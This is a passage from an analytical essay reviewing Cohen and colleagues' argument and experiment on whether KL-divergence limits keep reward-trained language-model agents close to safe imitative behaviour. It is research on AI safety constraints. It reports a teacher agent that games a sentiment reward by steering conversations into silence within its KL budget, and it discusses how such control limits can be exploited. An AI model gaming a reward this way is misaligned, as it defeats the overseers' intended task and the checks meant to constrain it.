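Cohen and colleagues compare Proposition 2 with the experience of self-driving car companies, which they say keep meeting unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets, but they give no figures. Even if they are right, Proposition 2 concerns how briefly one can describe the simplest new condition, not how often new conditions arise. It would hold even on a road where nothing changed except the time.

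How often novelty arises depends on the environment. Suppose there are 10,000 kinds of rare road condition, each with a 1 in 10 million chance of occurring per mile. At first, a car meets a new kind about every 1,000 miles. After 10 million miles of data, the interval is about 2,700 miles, and after 100 million it is 22 million miles. More data would nearly eliminate novelty on such roads. Novelty stays common only if ever rarer conditions keep appearing, and only driving data can show whether they do.

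The comparison fits premise 1 better, since a model of human drivers has little basis for predicting what they would do in a condition none of them has faced. But a car struggles because it doesn't know the right response, while the agent in the theorem needs the event only as a signal to switch. For the agent, an unusual but harmless road sign would work as well as a dangerous obstacle.

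## The experiment with a language model playing a teacher

Cohen and colleagues tested parts of their argument on a language model. They trained an agent to play the teacher in a written conversation, rewarded it when the student's replies sounded positive, and capped its total KL divergence from the base model at 10 or 20 nats per episode. The agents with 20 nats learned to say nothing, and the agents with 10 nats learned this only partly.

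### The conversation

The base model is Mixtral-8x7B, released by Mistral AI in 2023, in the version trained only to predict text. Each episode begins with a short opening transcript. The agent writes the teacher's words, adding tokens after "Teacher:" until it starts a line for the student. Mixtral then writes the student's reply and ends it by starting a new line for the teacher. The agent's reward is a score from 0 to 1 that DistilBERT, a small sentiment classifier, gives the reply. The episode ends when the transcript reaches 256 tokens, and late rewards count as much as early ones.

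Mixtral writes the student's lines and also serves as the base policy for the teacher's. The base policy uses Mixtral's ordinary probabilities, but the student runs at a temperature of 0.05, which raises each probability to the power 20 and rescales. If one token is 1.5 times as likely as the runner-up, this makes it about 3,300 times as likely, so the student nearly always writes Mixtral's most likely token, even when its lead is small. The student is part of the environment, so its lines add nothing to the agent's KL divergence.

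### Why a penalty per token failed

Cohen and colleagues first tried the usual method, a fixed penalty for each nat of divergence at each token, but could not find a penalty size that worked. Once the agent discovered a strategy with enough reward, the reward outweighed the penalty. A penalty large enough to prevent this stopped the agent from learning anything.

The mathematics of the penalty suggests why. In *Lecture 10* of his course on training language models, Lambert derives the best policy under a penalty of λ per nat. This policy multiplies the base policy's probability for each complete text by exp(reward/λ), then rescales the results to sum to 1. Suppose that silence has probability e^−10 under the base policy and earns 10 more units of reward per episode than ordinary conversation. The odds of silence under the best policy are then exp(10/λ − 10) to 1. The agent falls silent in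 0.7 percent of episodes with λ = 2, 3 percent with λ = 1.5, half with λ = 1, and 92 percent with λ = 0.8. Both behaviours are common only in a narrow range of λ, and the developer doesn't know in advance where that range lies.

An early alternative was to adjust λ automatically to hold the divergence near a target. Lambert says that in the first work that trained language models on human preferences, each update changed λ by at most 2 percent. These adjustments keep the average divergence over many episodes near the target, but a single episode can still go far beyond it.

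Cohen and colleagues instead built the limit into the policy. The 2025 paper *Rethinking Large Language Model Distillation* makes a similar change in another setting, replacing a weighted penalty with a fixed threshold on the divergence between a model and the one it learns from.

### How the policy keeps to its budget

The agent's network reads the activations of Mixtral's last three hidden layers and the fraction of the episode remaining. It has one output for each of the 32,000 tokens in the vocabulary, plus one extra. Adding the token outputs to Mixtral's scores gives a proposed distribution, a. The extra output sets the share of the remaining KL budget to use on the next token, which is 1/16 at the start of training.

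The agent then samples from a blend of the proposal and Mixtral's distribution b,

α · a + (1 − α) · b,

where a binary search finds the α between 0 and 1 at which the blend's divergence from b equals the chosen amount. If even the pure proposal is too close to b to use that amount, α is 1. After each token, the remaining budget falls by log(π/β) for the token that the agent actually chose.

An agent with 20 nats left might use 1/16 of them, or 1.25 nats, on a token that Mixtral would choose once in 10,000 times. If the proposal always picks this token, the search gives an α of about 0.19. If the agent then samples the token, its budget drops by 7.5 nats to 12.5. Otherwise the budget rises slightly, to 20.2, because the agent has taken an action that was a little more probable under Mixtral than under its own policy.

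Training ran for 6 million steps and used proximal policy optimisation, a standard algorithm for learning from reward. The budget rose from zero to its final value over the first half of training.

### Silence

The 20-nat agents use much of their budget in the first few replies to establish a pattern in which neither the teacher nor the student writes anything. From then on, Mixtral predicts more empty lines, so continuing the pattern adds little divergence. This behaviour resembles the switching policy in the proof of Theorem 1.

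An empty reply from the student counts as neutral and earns a mediocre 0.5, but rewards add up over the episode and empty exchanges are short. If an empty exchange takes 8 tokens, 32 of them fit into an episode and earn 16, while ordinary exchanges of 40 tokens that earn 0.9 each would total about 5. The 20-nat policy in the printed transcript also switched from double to single spacing, which made room for more exchanges, again with a roughly one-time increase in divergence.

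A budget of 10 nats was too small for the agent to make the change of spacing or guarantee empty replies. It still used almost the whole budget to make empty replies more likely, with what Cohen and colleagues call moderate success.

The policy's design explains some of the early use of the budget. An agent that always uses 1/16 of what remains will, on average, have used half its budget after 11 tokens, whatever its objective. Training can change that share, but it starts from a setting that favours early use. The design does not explain why the silence lasts after most of the budget has gone. That requires Mixtral to assign a high probability to continued silence.

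### Total and per-token divergence

Cohen and colleagues then retrained the agents on episodes of 512 tokens with the same total budgets, which halves the average divergence per token. Empty replies were still about as frequent as before with a budget of 10 nats, and they were more frequent with 20. The agent has to derail the conversation only once, and a longer episode has more text after that point.

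Agents with a KL budget of 20 nats over 512 tokens were silent far more consistently than agents with 10 nats over 256 tokens, although both budgets average 0.039 nats per token. Cohen and colleagues conclude that developers should think in terms of total KL divergence. The 512-token runs included 3 million additional training steps, so the extra training may account for some of the increase in silence.

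The advice matters most for long outputs, because at 0.001 nats per token a reasoning trace of 20,000 tokens accumulates 20 nats. The sample code in Lambert's lecture adds up the log-ratios over the whole text, so anyone who monitors training this way already has the total. But Lambert reports that the recipes for the recent language models GLM-5, Kimi K2 and Kimi K3 include no KL penalty towards a reference model, and that other recipes mostly use a small fixed one. He also says rewards that a program can verify, such as a correct answer in mathematics, are much less prone to this kind of exploitation than learned reward models. The sentiment classifier is a learned reward, so the experiment bears more directly on training with human preferences than on training with checkable answers.

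### The judge's comparisons

To compare behaviour on a larger scale, Cohen and colleagues showed pairs of transcripts to OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo and asked which teacher was better and which was more complex or unpredictable. The table gives the share of pairs each side won, with 95 percent confidence intervals in percentage points.

| Comparison | "Better" | "More complex/unpredictable" |
|---|---|---|
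| 20 nats against base model | 11.3% to 88.7% (±3.6) | 4.0% to 96.0% (±2.2) |
| 10 nats against base model | 15.3% to 84.7% (±4.1) | 29.0% to 71.0% (±5.1) |
| 20 nats against 10 nats | 17.7% to 82.3% (±4.3) | 14.3% to 85.7% (±4.0) |

The less optimised teacher won every comparison. The widths of the intervals correspond to about 300 pairs per comparison. The intervals reflect only the choice of transcripts, so they do not show how much the results would vary with a newly trained set of agents.

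GPT-3.5-turbo was a weak judge even in 2024, but the judgement it had to make was easy, since few people would prefer a teacher who ignores the student. Its judgements of complexity are less informative because they are based on an impression of the transcripts, which need not match the program length used in the theory.

### The 1-in-22,000 inference

The agents are close to Mixtral by construction, but for the experiment to support the theory, they also have to be further from the process that generated Mixtral's training text. Cohen and colleagues argue that they are. A policy within 10 nats of that process can make an event certain only if the event has a probability of at least about 1 in 22,000 under the process. A policy that always falls silent is therefore more than 10 nats away if teachers fall silent in a smaller share of the conversations the process generates. Cohen and colleagues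 find it implausible that even 1 in 22,000 teachers would repeatedly say nothing to a student who writes things like "I didn't want to bother you". They therefore guess that the 10-nat agent is more than 10 nats from the process, although it is within 10 nats of Mixtral.

This is a guess about a frequency that nobody has counted. Mixtral's training text may include speaker labels with nothing after them, as in a worksheet for pupils to fill in or a script that lost its dialogue when copied. Real teachers may almost never say nothing on their turn, while documents with blank "Teacher:" lines are fairly common. Empty lines are surely rarer halfway through a real conversation than in a worksheet, but it matters here how much rarer they are.

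The calculation also assumes that the agent always falls silent, which the 10-nat agents did not. The inequality for rare events gives the thresholds for agents that fall silent less often. If the agent produces the silent pattern in 90 percent of episodes, silence alone puts it more than 10 nats from the data only if fewer than one conversation in 96,000 has that pattern. At 50 percent, the threshold is one in 1.9 billion. The 20-nat agents fall silent much more reliably, but even for an agent that always does, silence alone accounts for more than 20 nats only if fewer than one conversation in 485 million has the pattern. Other differences between the agent and the data could account for part of the distance, but the inference still requires silence to be much rarer than one conversation in 22,000.

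A better test would use a demonstrator that one can sample from. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (Pipis, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compares language models with the larger models whose outputs they learned to imitate. On problems from a high-school mathematics contest, OpenThinker3-1.5B got stuck repeating the same passage in 30 percent of its answers, while QwQ-32B, the model it imitated, did so in 4 percent. Both frequencies were measured, and they show that the imitator got stuck more often than its demonstrator.

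However, both models always chose their most likely token, which exaggerates small errors. The loops largely disappeared with ordinary random sampling. KL divergence depends on the probabilities used in ordinary sampling, so the result shows that imitation errs toward repetition but doesn't measure the error in nats.

### Repetition as an explanation

Mixtral may make silence easy to reach simply because language models tend to repeat themselves. This tendency is strong in models trained only to predict text. Mahaut and Franzon (2025), in *Repetitions are not all alike*, gave Pythia-1.4B the first 50 characters of each of 16,000 human-written sentences and always took its most likely next token. The model ended up repeating a sequence in 82 percent of cases, and its confidence rose with each repetition. *LoopGuard* (2026) likewise describes such loops as self-reinforcing and hard to escape.

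Mahaut and Franzon also found that more than one mechanism sustains the repetition. When they put two copies of a passage into the prompt, the model's confidence started low and rose quickly, and certain attention heads, the components that look back at earlier text, helped it to copy. When repetition arose by itself after ordinary text, two of the same heads became fully active only after the text contained two copies. If Mixtral works similarly, the agent would have to force the first few silent exchanges and could then rely on copying. This matches the experiment, where the first few replies account for most of the divergence.

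A Bayes mixture would behave in much the same way. Pipis and colleagues trained a small network on random walks through a graph and replaced one walk in 1,000 with an endless loop between two points. The change made almost no difference at the start of a walk, but after the network had gone round the loop several times, it gave another trip a probability close to 1. Bayes' rule predicts this, because each trip round the loop has probability 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 in an ordinary walk and 1 in an endless loop. The odds of an endless loop start at about 1 to 1,000 and grow by a factor of 4.8 with each trip, so after five trips its probability is 71 percent. The twins in the proof of Theorem 1 gain weight from the agent's own actions in the same way.

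Repetition is thus partly an example of what Cohen and colleagues describe, since "the same again" is about as short as a description can be. But their claim covers all behaviour with short descriptions. A teacher who counts upwards in sevens is also following a very short program, and a model with a particular tendency to copy would not necessarily make that easy. Because silence is both simple and repetitive, the experiment cannot separate a general bias towards simple behaviour from a specific tendency to copy. Rewarding the agent for a simple pattern that never repeats itself, with the same budget, would help to tell them apart.

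The source of the repetition also matters. If Mixtral predicts that silence will continue because it does continue in the training text, the prediction is correct and the agent may be no further from the data than from the model. If the network adds its own bias towards repetition, the agent really is further from the data. *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition* (Vera Zúñiga, 2026) offers some evidence that the network contributes. Starting from 96 random pairs of tokens, the study repeatedly took each model's most likely next token, given only the previous two, and counted how often the model ended up repeating one token forever. Pythia-160m did so from 43 percent of the starting pairs and GPT-Neo-125m from 5 percent, although the models are similar in size and were trained on the same text. Pythia settled on the newline, which also makes up most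 of an empty reply.

That evidence is only loosely connected to a conversation between a teacher and a student. Vera Zúñiga stresses that the measure applies to models that see two tokens and no prompt. The effect vanished in four of six models when they had 16 tokens of context, and the teacher's agent sees the entire transcript.

The two explanations make different predictions about stronger base models. Pipis and colleagues found that larger models loop less. A Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters looped in 76 percent of its answers, and one with 32 billion looped in 37 percent. If this kind of repetition made silence easy, the same silence should require more nats with a stronger base model. The theory of Cohen and colleagues predicts a smaller increase, at least in novel situations, because even an ideal predictor gives simple behaviour some probability there.

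### What the experiment tests

Cohen and colleagues say that the experiment shows premises 1, 2 and 4 in practice but does not test premise 3. The evidence is strongest for premise 2, that a policy trained on reward can exploit the probability the imitator assigns to unusual behaviour. The agents found a behaviour that Mixtral would rarely produce by itself and made it their normal behaviour within a fixed KL budget. The evidence for premise 1 depends on the guess about how often silence occurs in the data.

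Premise 4 concerns simple behaviour in novel situations. The agent's silence is simple, but the experiment includes no complicated behaviour with an equal reward for comparison, so it can't show that simplicity made the difference. Also, nothing unprecedented has to happen before the agent switches. It begins to change the conversation within its first few replies, in a situation that is quite ordinary for a model of written dialogue.

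Premise 3 is about why near-optimal policies are simple, but in this experiment the best behaviour was simple because of incidental details of the reward. Silence does well because the classifier's score for an empty reply is 0.5 and the episode has a fixed length. Cohen and colleagues call silence likely reward-optimal, but it may not be. If the student answered "Thank you!" each time, adding three tokens to each exchange and scoring 0.99, an episode would have room for 23 exchanges and earn almost 23 instead of 16. The agents may have learned a good strategy that was easy to find rather than the optimal one.

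The student's low temperature probably helped them find it. Once Mixtral assigns a slightly higher probability to an empty reply from the student than to any other, the student gives one almost every time, without using any of the agent's budget. All the reasoning models that Pipis and colleagues tested looped at low temperatures. The experiment did not include a student sampled at temperature 1, which would sometimes have given a non-empty reply and broken the pattern.

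Each run took days on two large processors, so there were only seven, three with 20 nats and four with 10. One of the 10-nat agents learned to earn much less reward than the others, and Cohen and colleagues discarded that run as insufficiently optimised. That is reasonable if the question is what a well-optimised agent does, but training did fail to produce one in a quarter of the 10-nat runs. All the runs used the same environment and base model. The agent's policy was a single layer of weights on top of Mixtral's activations, and such a policy may learn a uniform habit like silence more easily than a strategy with many steps. If so, the agents' simplicity would reflect the training method as well as the base model.

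One reader drew a comparison with adversarial attacks on image classifiers, in which the altered images look almost unchanged. The silent teacher is close to the base model in nats, but anyone who reads the transcript notices the change immediately. The same reader suggested using this by checking text at several scales, so that a summary of the conversation has to look normal as well as each token. A summary such as "the teacher ignored the student" would stand out to a person, but the reader acknowledged that someone would have to test whether a model would also give it a low probability.

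## Whether trained language models keep simple behaviour probable

Premises 1 and 4 are theorems about a Bayes mixture over all programs, and no trained network is such a mixture. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that results from algorithmic information theory may not apply in practice. They cite Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, who argues that neural networks generalise well because they approximate a preference for short programs.

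The argument applies to a network only if the network updates its predictions on recent behaviour, so that a new pattern soon adds little further KL divergence. The network must also give behaviour with a short description enough probability before any evidence for that behaviour has appeared.

### Learning in training and learning in context

A language model learns during training, which changes its weights. Afterwards the weights stay fixed, but the model's predictions still adapt to the text in its context, which researchers call in-context learning. In Theorem 1, the demonstrator's record is the early part of one long history, whereas a language model learns from most of that record during training.

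The tests of Bayesian behaviour described below all examine learning in context. One set, the "Bayesian wind tunnels" of Agarwal, Dalal and Misra, compared small transformers, the type of network behind language models, with exact Bayesian predictions. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) discusses these tests and accepts that a trained network can approximate Bayesian predictions in controlled tasks, but denies that this makes training itself a form of Bayesian updating over the weights.

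In theory, the two kinds of learning are connected by the result Li and Teng start from, that a Bayes mixture of the training sources minimises log loss. Each source's prior weight is its frequency in training, so the result does not favour short programs. With unlimited data, a perfectly trained network would give zero probability to anything its demonstrators never do in the situations they meet, but log loss would not constrain its predictions in other situations. A simplicity bias therefore has to come from the sources or from how the network extrapolates beyond its data.

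### The martingale test

If the order of observations carries no information, a Bayesian predictor's forecast for the next observation must equal its forecast for any later one. Forecasts with this property form a martingale. The mixture of strict and generous demonstrators has this property. It gives the first complaint a 0.059 chance of a refund. The second complaint's chance is 0.425 if the first received a refund and 0.036 if it received a reply. Weighted by how likely each case is, these two forecasts again average 0.059.

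Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, used this property as a test. They gave language models 50 flips of a coin that landed heads with probability 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7, had the models continue the sequence, and compared the continuations with those of a Bayesian predictor that starts from a uniform prior. Most models stayed within the expected range over 25 generated flips, with GPT-4 the main exception, but departures were more common over 100 flips. Every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed when the data were numbers from a normal distribution. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also departed from the Bayesian predictor on invented records of symptoms and diseases.

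On the coin flips, the largest GPT-3 model did better than GPT-3.5, which did better than GPT-4. Falck and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning, further training to follow instructions, may explain why the two newer models did worse. If so, a base policy that has only learned to predict text may be closer to Bayesian than the assistant built from it.

They concluded that in-context learning is not Bayesian. That is too broad for the argument about KL limits, because Solomonoff's mixture includes hypotheses in which order matters and so can fail the same test. Suppose the weights are 0.8 on the strict demonstrator, 0.1 on the generous one and 0.1 on a third who alternates between replies and refunds, starting with a reply. Before any data arrive, the chance of a refund is then 0.058 for the first complaint and 0.158 for the second. Order also matters for the twins in the proof of Theorem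 1, which change their behaviour after a novel event. A failed test is evidence against a predictor that gives no weight to hypotheses in which order matters, but not against Bayes mixtures in general.

Later work found that some of the failures are temporary. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, had Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B answer the same multiple-choice question many times in a row, with the earlier answers still in context. In their example with Llama, the probabilities drifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled. Placing five independently sampled answers in the prompt removed most of the drift and raised Llama's accuracy on a commonsense benchmark from 50 to 78 percent, which matched its accuracy when it answered each question once.

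Settling down is necessary for the martingale property but doesn't prove it. Kim and colleagues suggest that the earlier answers give the model a summary of its own uncertainty. The lifetime guarantee in Theorem 1 depends on similar feedback, since the mixture must learn from the agent's own actions. However, the answers in this experiment came from the model's own distribution, while a reward-trained agent takes actions that the base model would rarely produce.

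### Log loss relative to a Bayesian predictor

The proof of Theorem 1 requires the predictor to give a whole sequence of actions at least a fixed fraction of the probability that a simple policy gives it, but does not require forecasts to be independent of order. Log loss summed over the sequence measures the required property more directly than the martingale test does.

Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, make a related reply to the martingale critics. They prove that sensitivity to order adds a measurable amount to a predictor's log loss, and argue that this amount can be small. After 256 symbols, the forecasts of Qwen2.5-7B were 0.020 bits per prediction from the Bayesian ones with two possible symbols and 0.039 bits with four. For the 14-billion-parameter version, the figures were 0.011 and 0.022. The error was larger, at 0.318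 bits after 100 examples, when the 7-billion-parameter model had the harder task of continuing a series of numbers that depended on two others.

These averages reveal little about very improbable actions. Before computing the figures for symbols, Chlon and colleagues mixed each forecast with 1 percent of a uniform distribution, so when there were two options, neither could have a probability below 0.5 percent. Even without that adjustment, rare options hardly affect the average. Suppose the Bayesian predictor gives an action a probability of 1 in 1,000 and the network gives it 1 in a million. This adds only 0.0085 bits to the measured error, less than any of the four figures for symbols. But a policy that always takes the action has a KL divergence of 13.8 nats from the network, compared with 6.9 from the Bayesian predictor.

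Another of their results is closer to premise 1. After a single example from a set of four symbols, the model's forecasts, averaged over orderings, left a probability of up to 0.68 for symbols that had not yet appeared. A predictor that copied the observed frequencies would have left none. The model was right to leave some, since one example is very little evidence. This result doesn't show whether a network would leave as much probability for unseen actions after billions of recorded ones.

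### Forgetting and overshooting

Language models also start with biases and give less weight to older evidence. Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) found in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* that every model they tested favoured heads before seeing any flips. Models without instruction tuning still gave heads a probability of about 60 to 80 percent when the prompt stated a different bias. Showing example flips improved the forecasts more than stating the bias did. Three flips helped considerably, but even 100 did not remove the error completely.

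Gupta and colleagues then changed the coin's probability of heads from 0.75 to 0.25 halfway through 100 flips. A Bayesian predictor that gives older flips less weight matched the models' forecasts better than one that weights all flips equally.

Forgetting could bring more simple policies within a KL limit. In the earlier refund example, 1,000 complaints with 10 refunds provided 919 bits of evidence against the half-and-half policy, compared with a policy that refunds 1 percent of the time. Suppose, for illustration, that each observation lost a tenth of its weight at every later step. The record would then count as about ten observations, and if the recent ones were all replies, the evidence against the half-and-half policy would be only about 10 bits. Such forgetting affects evidence in the prompt, not what training has stored in the weights.

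In *BayesBench*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) showed 100 coin flips, one at a time, to seven models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. The smaller models' estimates often stayed too close to even odds, while those of the larger models frequently moved too far towards 0 or 1.

After 75 heads in 100 flips, a Bayesian predictor with a uniform prior gives heads a probability of 0.745. If a model gives it 0.95 instead, a policy that makes the next flip tails adds 3.0 nats of KL divergence rather than 1.4. The first step of a new behaviour therefore adds more divergence than it would under the Bayesian predictor. But if the model becomes just as overconfident in the new pattern, later steps add less. Overconfidence could raise or lower the total, depending on how soon the model follows the new pattern.

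### Tests of simplicity bias

Evidence of Bayesian updating doesn't show which behaviours are most probable before a network has any data. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) reports that language models are more likely to generate sequences of low complexity, even when their weights are random. An untrained network can't have learned this bias from text, so at least part of the bias must come from the network's design and initial weights.

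The thesis uses Kolmogorov complexity (K), which cannot be computed, so experiments need a computable substitute. The two can differ greatly. For example, ordinary compression software finds almost no pattern in the first million digits of π, although a short program can print them.

This matters for premise 4, because the actions of a near-optimal policy may look complicated, like the digits of π, even if its program is short. A preference for simple-looking output makes it easier for an agent to fall silent or refund everything, but that preference doesn't show that a network gives any particular probability to the output of a short search program.

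*In-context learning and Occam's razor* (2024) uses prequential code length. To compute it, one trains a model on the data seen so far, records how many bits the model needs to encode the next item, and repeats this to the end of the data. For two refunds in a row, the mixture of strict and generous demonstrators needs 4.08 bits for the first and 1.23 for the second, a total of 5.32. This total plus the description length of the learning method is an upper limit on the K of the data. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) uses the same procedure to estimate the description length of the trained model, but retrains after each block of data instead of each item to save computation.

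Both measures take the learning method as given, while K starts from a bare programming language. A polite refusal in English requires a long program, but may take very few bits to specify given a network already trained on English. This second length is probably more relevant to a trained imitator than K. Such an imitator could easily reach some behaviours that have long programs while being unable to reach some that have short ones.

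*In-Context Occam's Razor* (2025) found that transformers choose the simpler of two hypotheses when the examples in the prompt fit both. The tasks were Markov chains, in which each symbol depends on the ones just before it, and linear regression. The simpler regression hypothesis used half as many variables, so complexity there means the number of adjustable quantities, not program length.

The study explains the choice by Bayes' rule with equal prior weights. A flexible hypothesis has to spread its probability over more possible data, so it gives less to the data that occur. For example, after 50 heads in 100 flips, a fair coin is about eight times as probable as a coin of unknown bias, if the two hypotheses started out equally probable and every value of the bias was equally likely. This preference for simplicity appears only after data arrive, whereas Premise 4 requires one that already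 exists when a novel situation begins. The result is therefore better evidence for Bayesian updating than for a simplicity prior.

*Learning Universal Predictors* (2024) is the most direct attempt to build Solomonoff's predictor into a network. It trained networks on data generated by universal Turing machines, idealised computers that can run any program. Li and Teng describe the programs that generated the data as limited in length and running time. The results suggested that networks can learn general prediction strategies from such data.

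This is evidence that a network can acquire a bias towards short programs when its training data have that bias. Human text contains no such collection of random programs. Even the artificial data can teach only part of the simplicity prior directly. If programs consist of random bits, a particular 30-bit program generates about one sequence in a billion, so a network trained on a billion sequences has almost no direct evidence about longer programs. Thirty bits is only 20.8 nats, and Theorem 1 usually needs hundreds of nats.

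### Finite capacity and limited computation

A network with finite capacity cannot copy the mixture everywhere, and training puts little pressure on it to do so after rare histories. Li and Teng's worst-case proof shows how large the resulting errors can be. If a history has probability q under the mixture, replacing the next N forecasts after it with even odds on two symbols adds at most q × N bits to the average log loss. When q is one in a million, 1,000 useless forecasts in a row add at most a thousandth of a bit.

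Such a failure would support premise 1 but weaken premise 4. Even odds give a forbidden action a probability of one half, so the first such action adds only 0.69 nats. But a network that keeps giving even odds never learns from the agent's actions, so 1,000 actions of any kind add 693 nats, whereas under the ideal mixture the total for a simple policy would level off.

Reward training could make these rare histories more common. Li and Teng prove that if a change of setting makes some sources up to C times as common as they were in training, the prediction error is at most of order log C + C × η, where η is the network's excess log loss. Their theorem covers a change in the sources, not an agent that chooses its own actions, but it gives a sense of scale. A KL divergence of 10 nats is enough to make an event 22,026 times as common. If η is 0.001 bits, C × η would then grow from 0.001 to 22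 bits.

A network also has limited computation for each forecast. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) measured how much this matters in *From Prompts to Posteriors*. In one task, models had to identify one of eight invented protein classes from the results of up to six experiments, and the prompt stated all the relevant probabilities. When five open models answered without writing out any reasoning, the probability they gave to the right class ended more than 30 percentage points below that of an ideal Bayesian agent. With reasoning switched on, the three models that supported it gave nearly exact probabilities.

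A harder version had no exact formula. Gemini 2.5 Pro identified the need for a simulation, but it sometimes reported invented results when it had no way to run one. When it could run code, it matched the Bayesian agent.

A base policy normally gives its probability for the next token without reasoning in writing first, so the weaker results are the relevant ones. These results matter most for near-optimal policies that require a long search, because a network that cannot carry out the search in one step cannot predict its result, however short the search program is. They hardly affect silence or constant refunds. The simplicity prior treats these two kinds of behaviour alike, but only the easily computed kind is likely to be close to a real network. A base model that reasons in writing could come closer to the other kind, although the words of its reasoning are also actions and count towards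 the KL divergence.

Confident errors are another difficulty. If a network gives too much probability to the demonstrator's usual behaviour continuing, it gives new behaviour less than an ideal predictor would, which makes a KL limit safer than the theory implies. If it gives high probability to something the demonstrator would never do, the limit offers little protection, for reasons unrelated to simplicity. Li and Teng show that the expected divergence of a predictor trained on finite data can be infinite, because the predictor may give zero probability to events missing from its training data. Language models avoid exact zeros, apart from rounding, because the formula that turns their scores into probabilities makes every probability positive, but it sets no useful minimum.

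### Measuring simple behaviour in unfamiliar contexts

Premise 4 requires a predictor that, in an unfamiliar situation, keeps substantial probability on simple actions its demonstrators never took. The coin flips and invented proteins don't test this, because they involve no demonstrator with forbidden actions. The silent teacher comes closer to testing it, but nobody knows how often silence occurs in Mixtral's training data.

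A better test would use an artificial demonstrator, so that researchers know exactly what it never does. They could train networks on its replies to complaints and then present a kind of message missing from the training data, such as an empty one. They would then supply a long series of refunds in reply to complaints and add up the network's log-probabilities for those refunds, which can measure probabilities far too small to observe by sampling.

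The total for a single refund would do little to distinguish different kinds of predictor, because their totals separate only as the series grows. The table compares three predictors. The first always assigns refunds a probability of 1 percent. The second assigns refunds and replies 50 percent each. The third is a mixture that puts a weight of 2^−40 on hypotheses that always refund after an empty message, and the rest of its weight on hypotheses that assign refunds 1 percent.

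| Refunds in a row | Always 1 percent | Even odds | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 23.0 nats | 3.5 nats | 23.0 nats |
| 10 | 46.1 nats | 6.9 nats | 27.7 nats |
| 100 | 461 nats | 69.3 nats | 27.7 nats |

The test would also need a pattern that is simple but not repetitive, to separate simplicity from copying. One such pattern is refunding only the complaints whose number is prime. There are 25 primes up to 100 and about 2.4 × 10^23 ways to choose 25 complaints out of 100, so the average probability of these patterns cannot exceed one in 2.4 × 10^23, which corresponds to 53.8 nats. If the network's total is far below 53.8 nats for the prime pattern but not for randomly chosen patterns, copying alone does not explain its bias towards the prime pattern.

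Repeating the test with more training data would show whether better imitation makes a KL limit safer. For an ideal mixture, the total for a simple pattern after a novel event should hardly change as demonstrations accumulate. If a network's total kept rising, developers could make the limit safer by collecting more data, contrary to the theory. If the total levelled off for constant refunds but not for the prime pattern, premise 4 would hold for repetitive behaviour but might fail for the search-based policies that Theorem 1 describes.

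## Whether reward training makes changes with short descriptions

Cohen and colleagues did not test premise 3. The closest evidence comes from researchers with other aims, such as making reward training more efficient or keeping it from damaging a model's existing abilities. Instead of program length, they measured how many of a model's parameters have to change for it to score well, how far the trained model moves from the base model in KL divergence, and which parts of a response account for that divergence.

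### Updates of thirteen numbers

Training normally adjusts all of a language model's billions of weights. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, leaves the original weights unchanged and adds the product of two thin matrices to each weight matrix. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, a full update has 16.8 million numbers, while a rank-1 update, the smallest kind, has 8,192.

*LoRA Without Regret* (2025), a study by the AI company Thinking Machines, reports that rank-1 updates matched full training when Llama-3.1-8B was trained with rewards for correct answers to school-level word problems (GSM8K) and harder competition problems (MATH). Low-rank updates also matched full training when Qwen3-8B learned from a larger and more difficult set of problems.

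Thinking Machines had expected this, because a reward contains little information. A single right-or-wrong score for each attempt at a problem supplies at most one bit. The MATH run used about 10,000 problems with 32 attempts each, so it supplied at most about 320,000 bits, and the rank-1 update had 3 million parameters to store them in. Supervised training on written examples supplies roughly one bit per token, and an example may have thousands of tokens. The limit of one bit per attempt may apply only to policy-gradient methods, which make rewarded outputs more likely.

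This count also limits description length. Someone with the base model, the training code, the problems and the random seed could in principle rebuild the trained model from the 320,000 scores. The correct answers would also be enough, since they determine the scores, and 10,000 answers of 10 bits each take 100,000 bits. The trained model can then be described by a fixed piece of code plus a description of the reward, much like the search program in the argument for premise 3. Unlike the search program, though, a training run isn't guaranteed to come close to the maximum.

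In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) used far smaller updates. Their method fixes random directions in which the weight matrices can change and trains only a few numbers, shared between matrices, that set how far to move. Reward training with 13 numbers of 16 bits each raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from 76 to 91 percent on GSM8K, and with 120 numbers it reached 95 percent. Supervised training with updates of the same sizes reached only 83 and 84 percent. Morris and colleagues suggest that in supervised training the model has to store every detail of a worked solution, relevant or not, while in reward training the reward distinguishes the details that matter.

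They also trained the model on harder problems and tested it on six mathematics benchmarks.

| Numbers trained | Bits, at 16 per number | Average score | Share of full training's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 40.3 | 0% |
| 13 | 208 | 50.1 | 66% |
| 196 | 3,136 | 53.2 | 87% |
| 392 | 6,272 | 54.4 | 95% |
| 100,352 | 1.6 million | 54.6 | 96% |
| 7.6 billion | 122 billion | 55.2 | 100% |

This is the right kind of evidence for premise 3, which requires only that some high-scoring policy has a short description. However, even full training averages only 55.2 out of 100, so the last rows of the table are close to what this training can achieve but far below the maximum reward. The number of bits needed also rises steeply, from 208 for two-thirds of the gain to about 6,000 for 95 percent of it.

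The headline result also depends on the starting point. The experiments behind the table take their baseline from earlier work. In them, the untrained model already scores 88.2 percent on GSM8K, and training 13 numbers adds 3.6 points instead of 15. Llama models needed about ten times as many numbers as Qwen models to reach the same performance, and Morris and colleagues note that Qwen may have seen similar problems before. They suggest that the model already has the knowledge it needs and that training changes only its style, for example by making its answers longer. If so, the 208 bits select an ability the base model already has, and most of that ability's description is in the base model's weights. Larger models needed smaller updates, as one would expect if they have more abilities to select from.

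### Sparse updates and rounding

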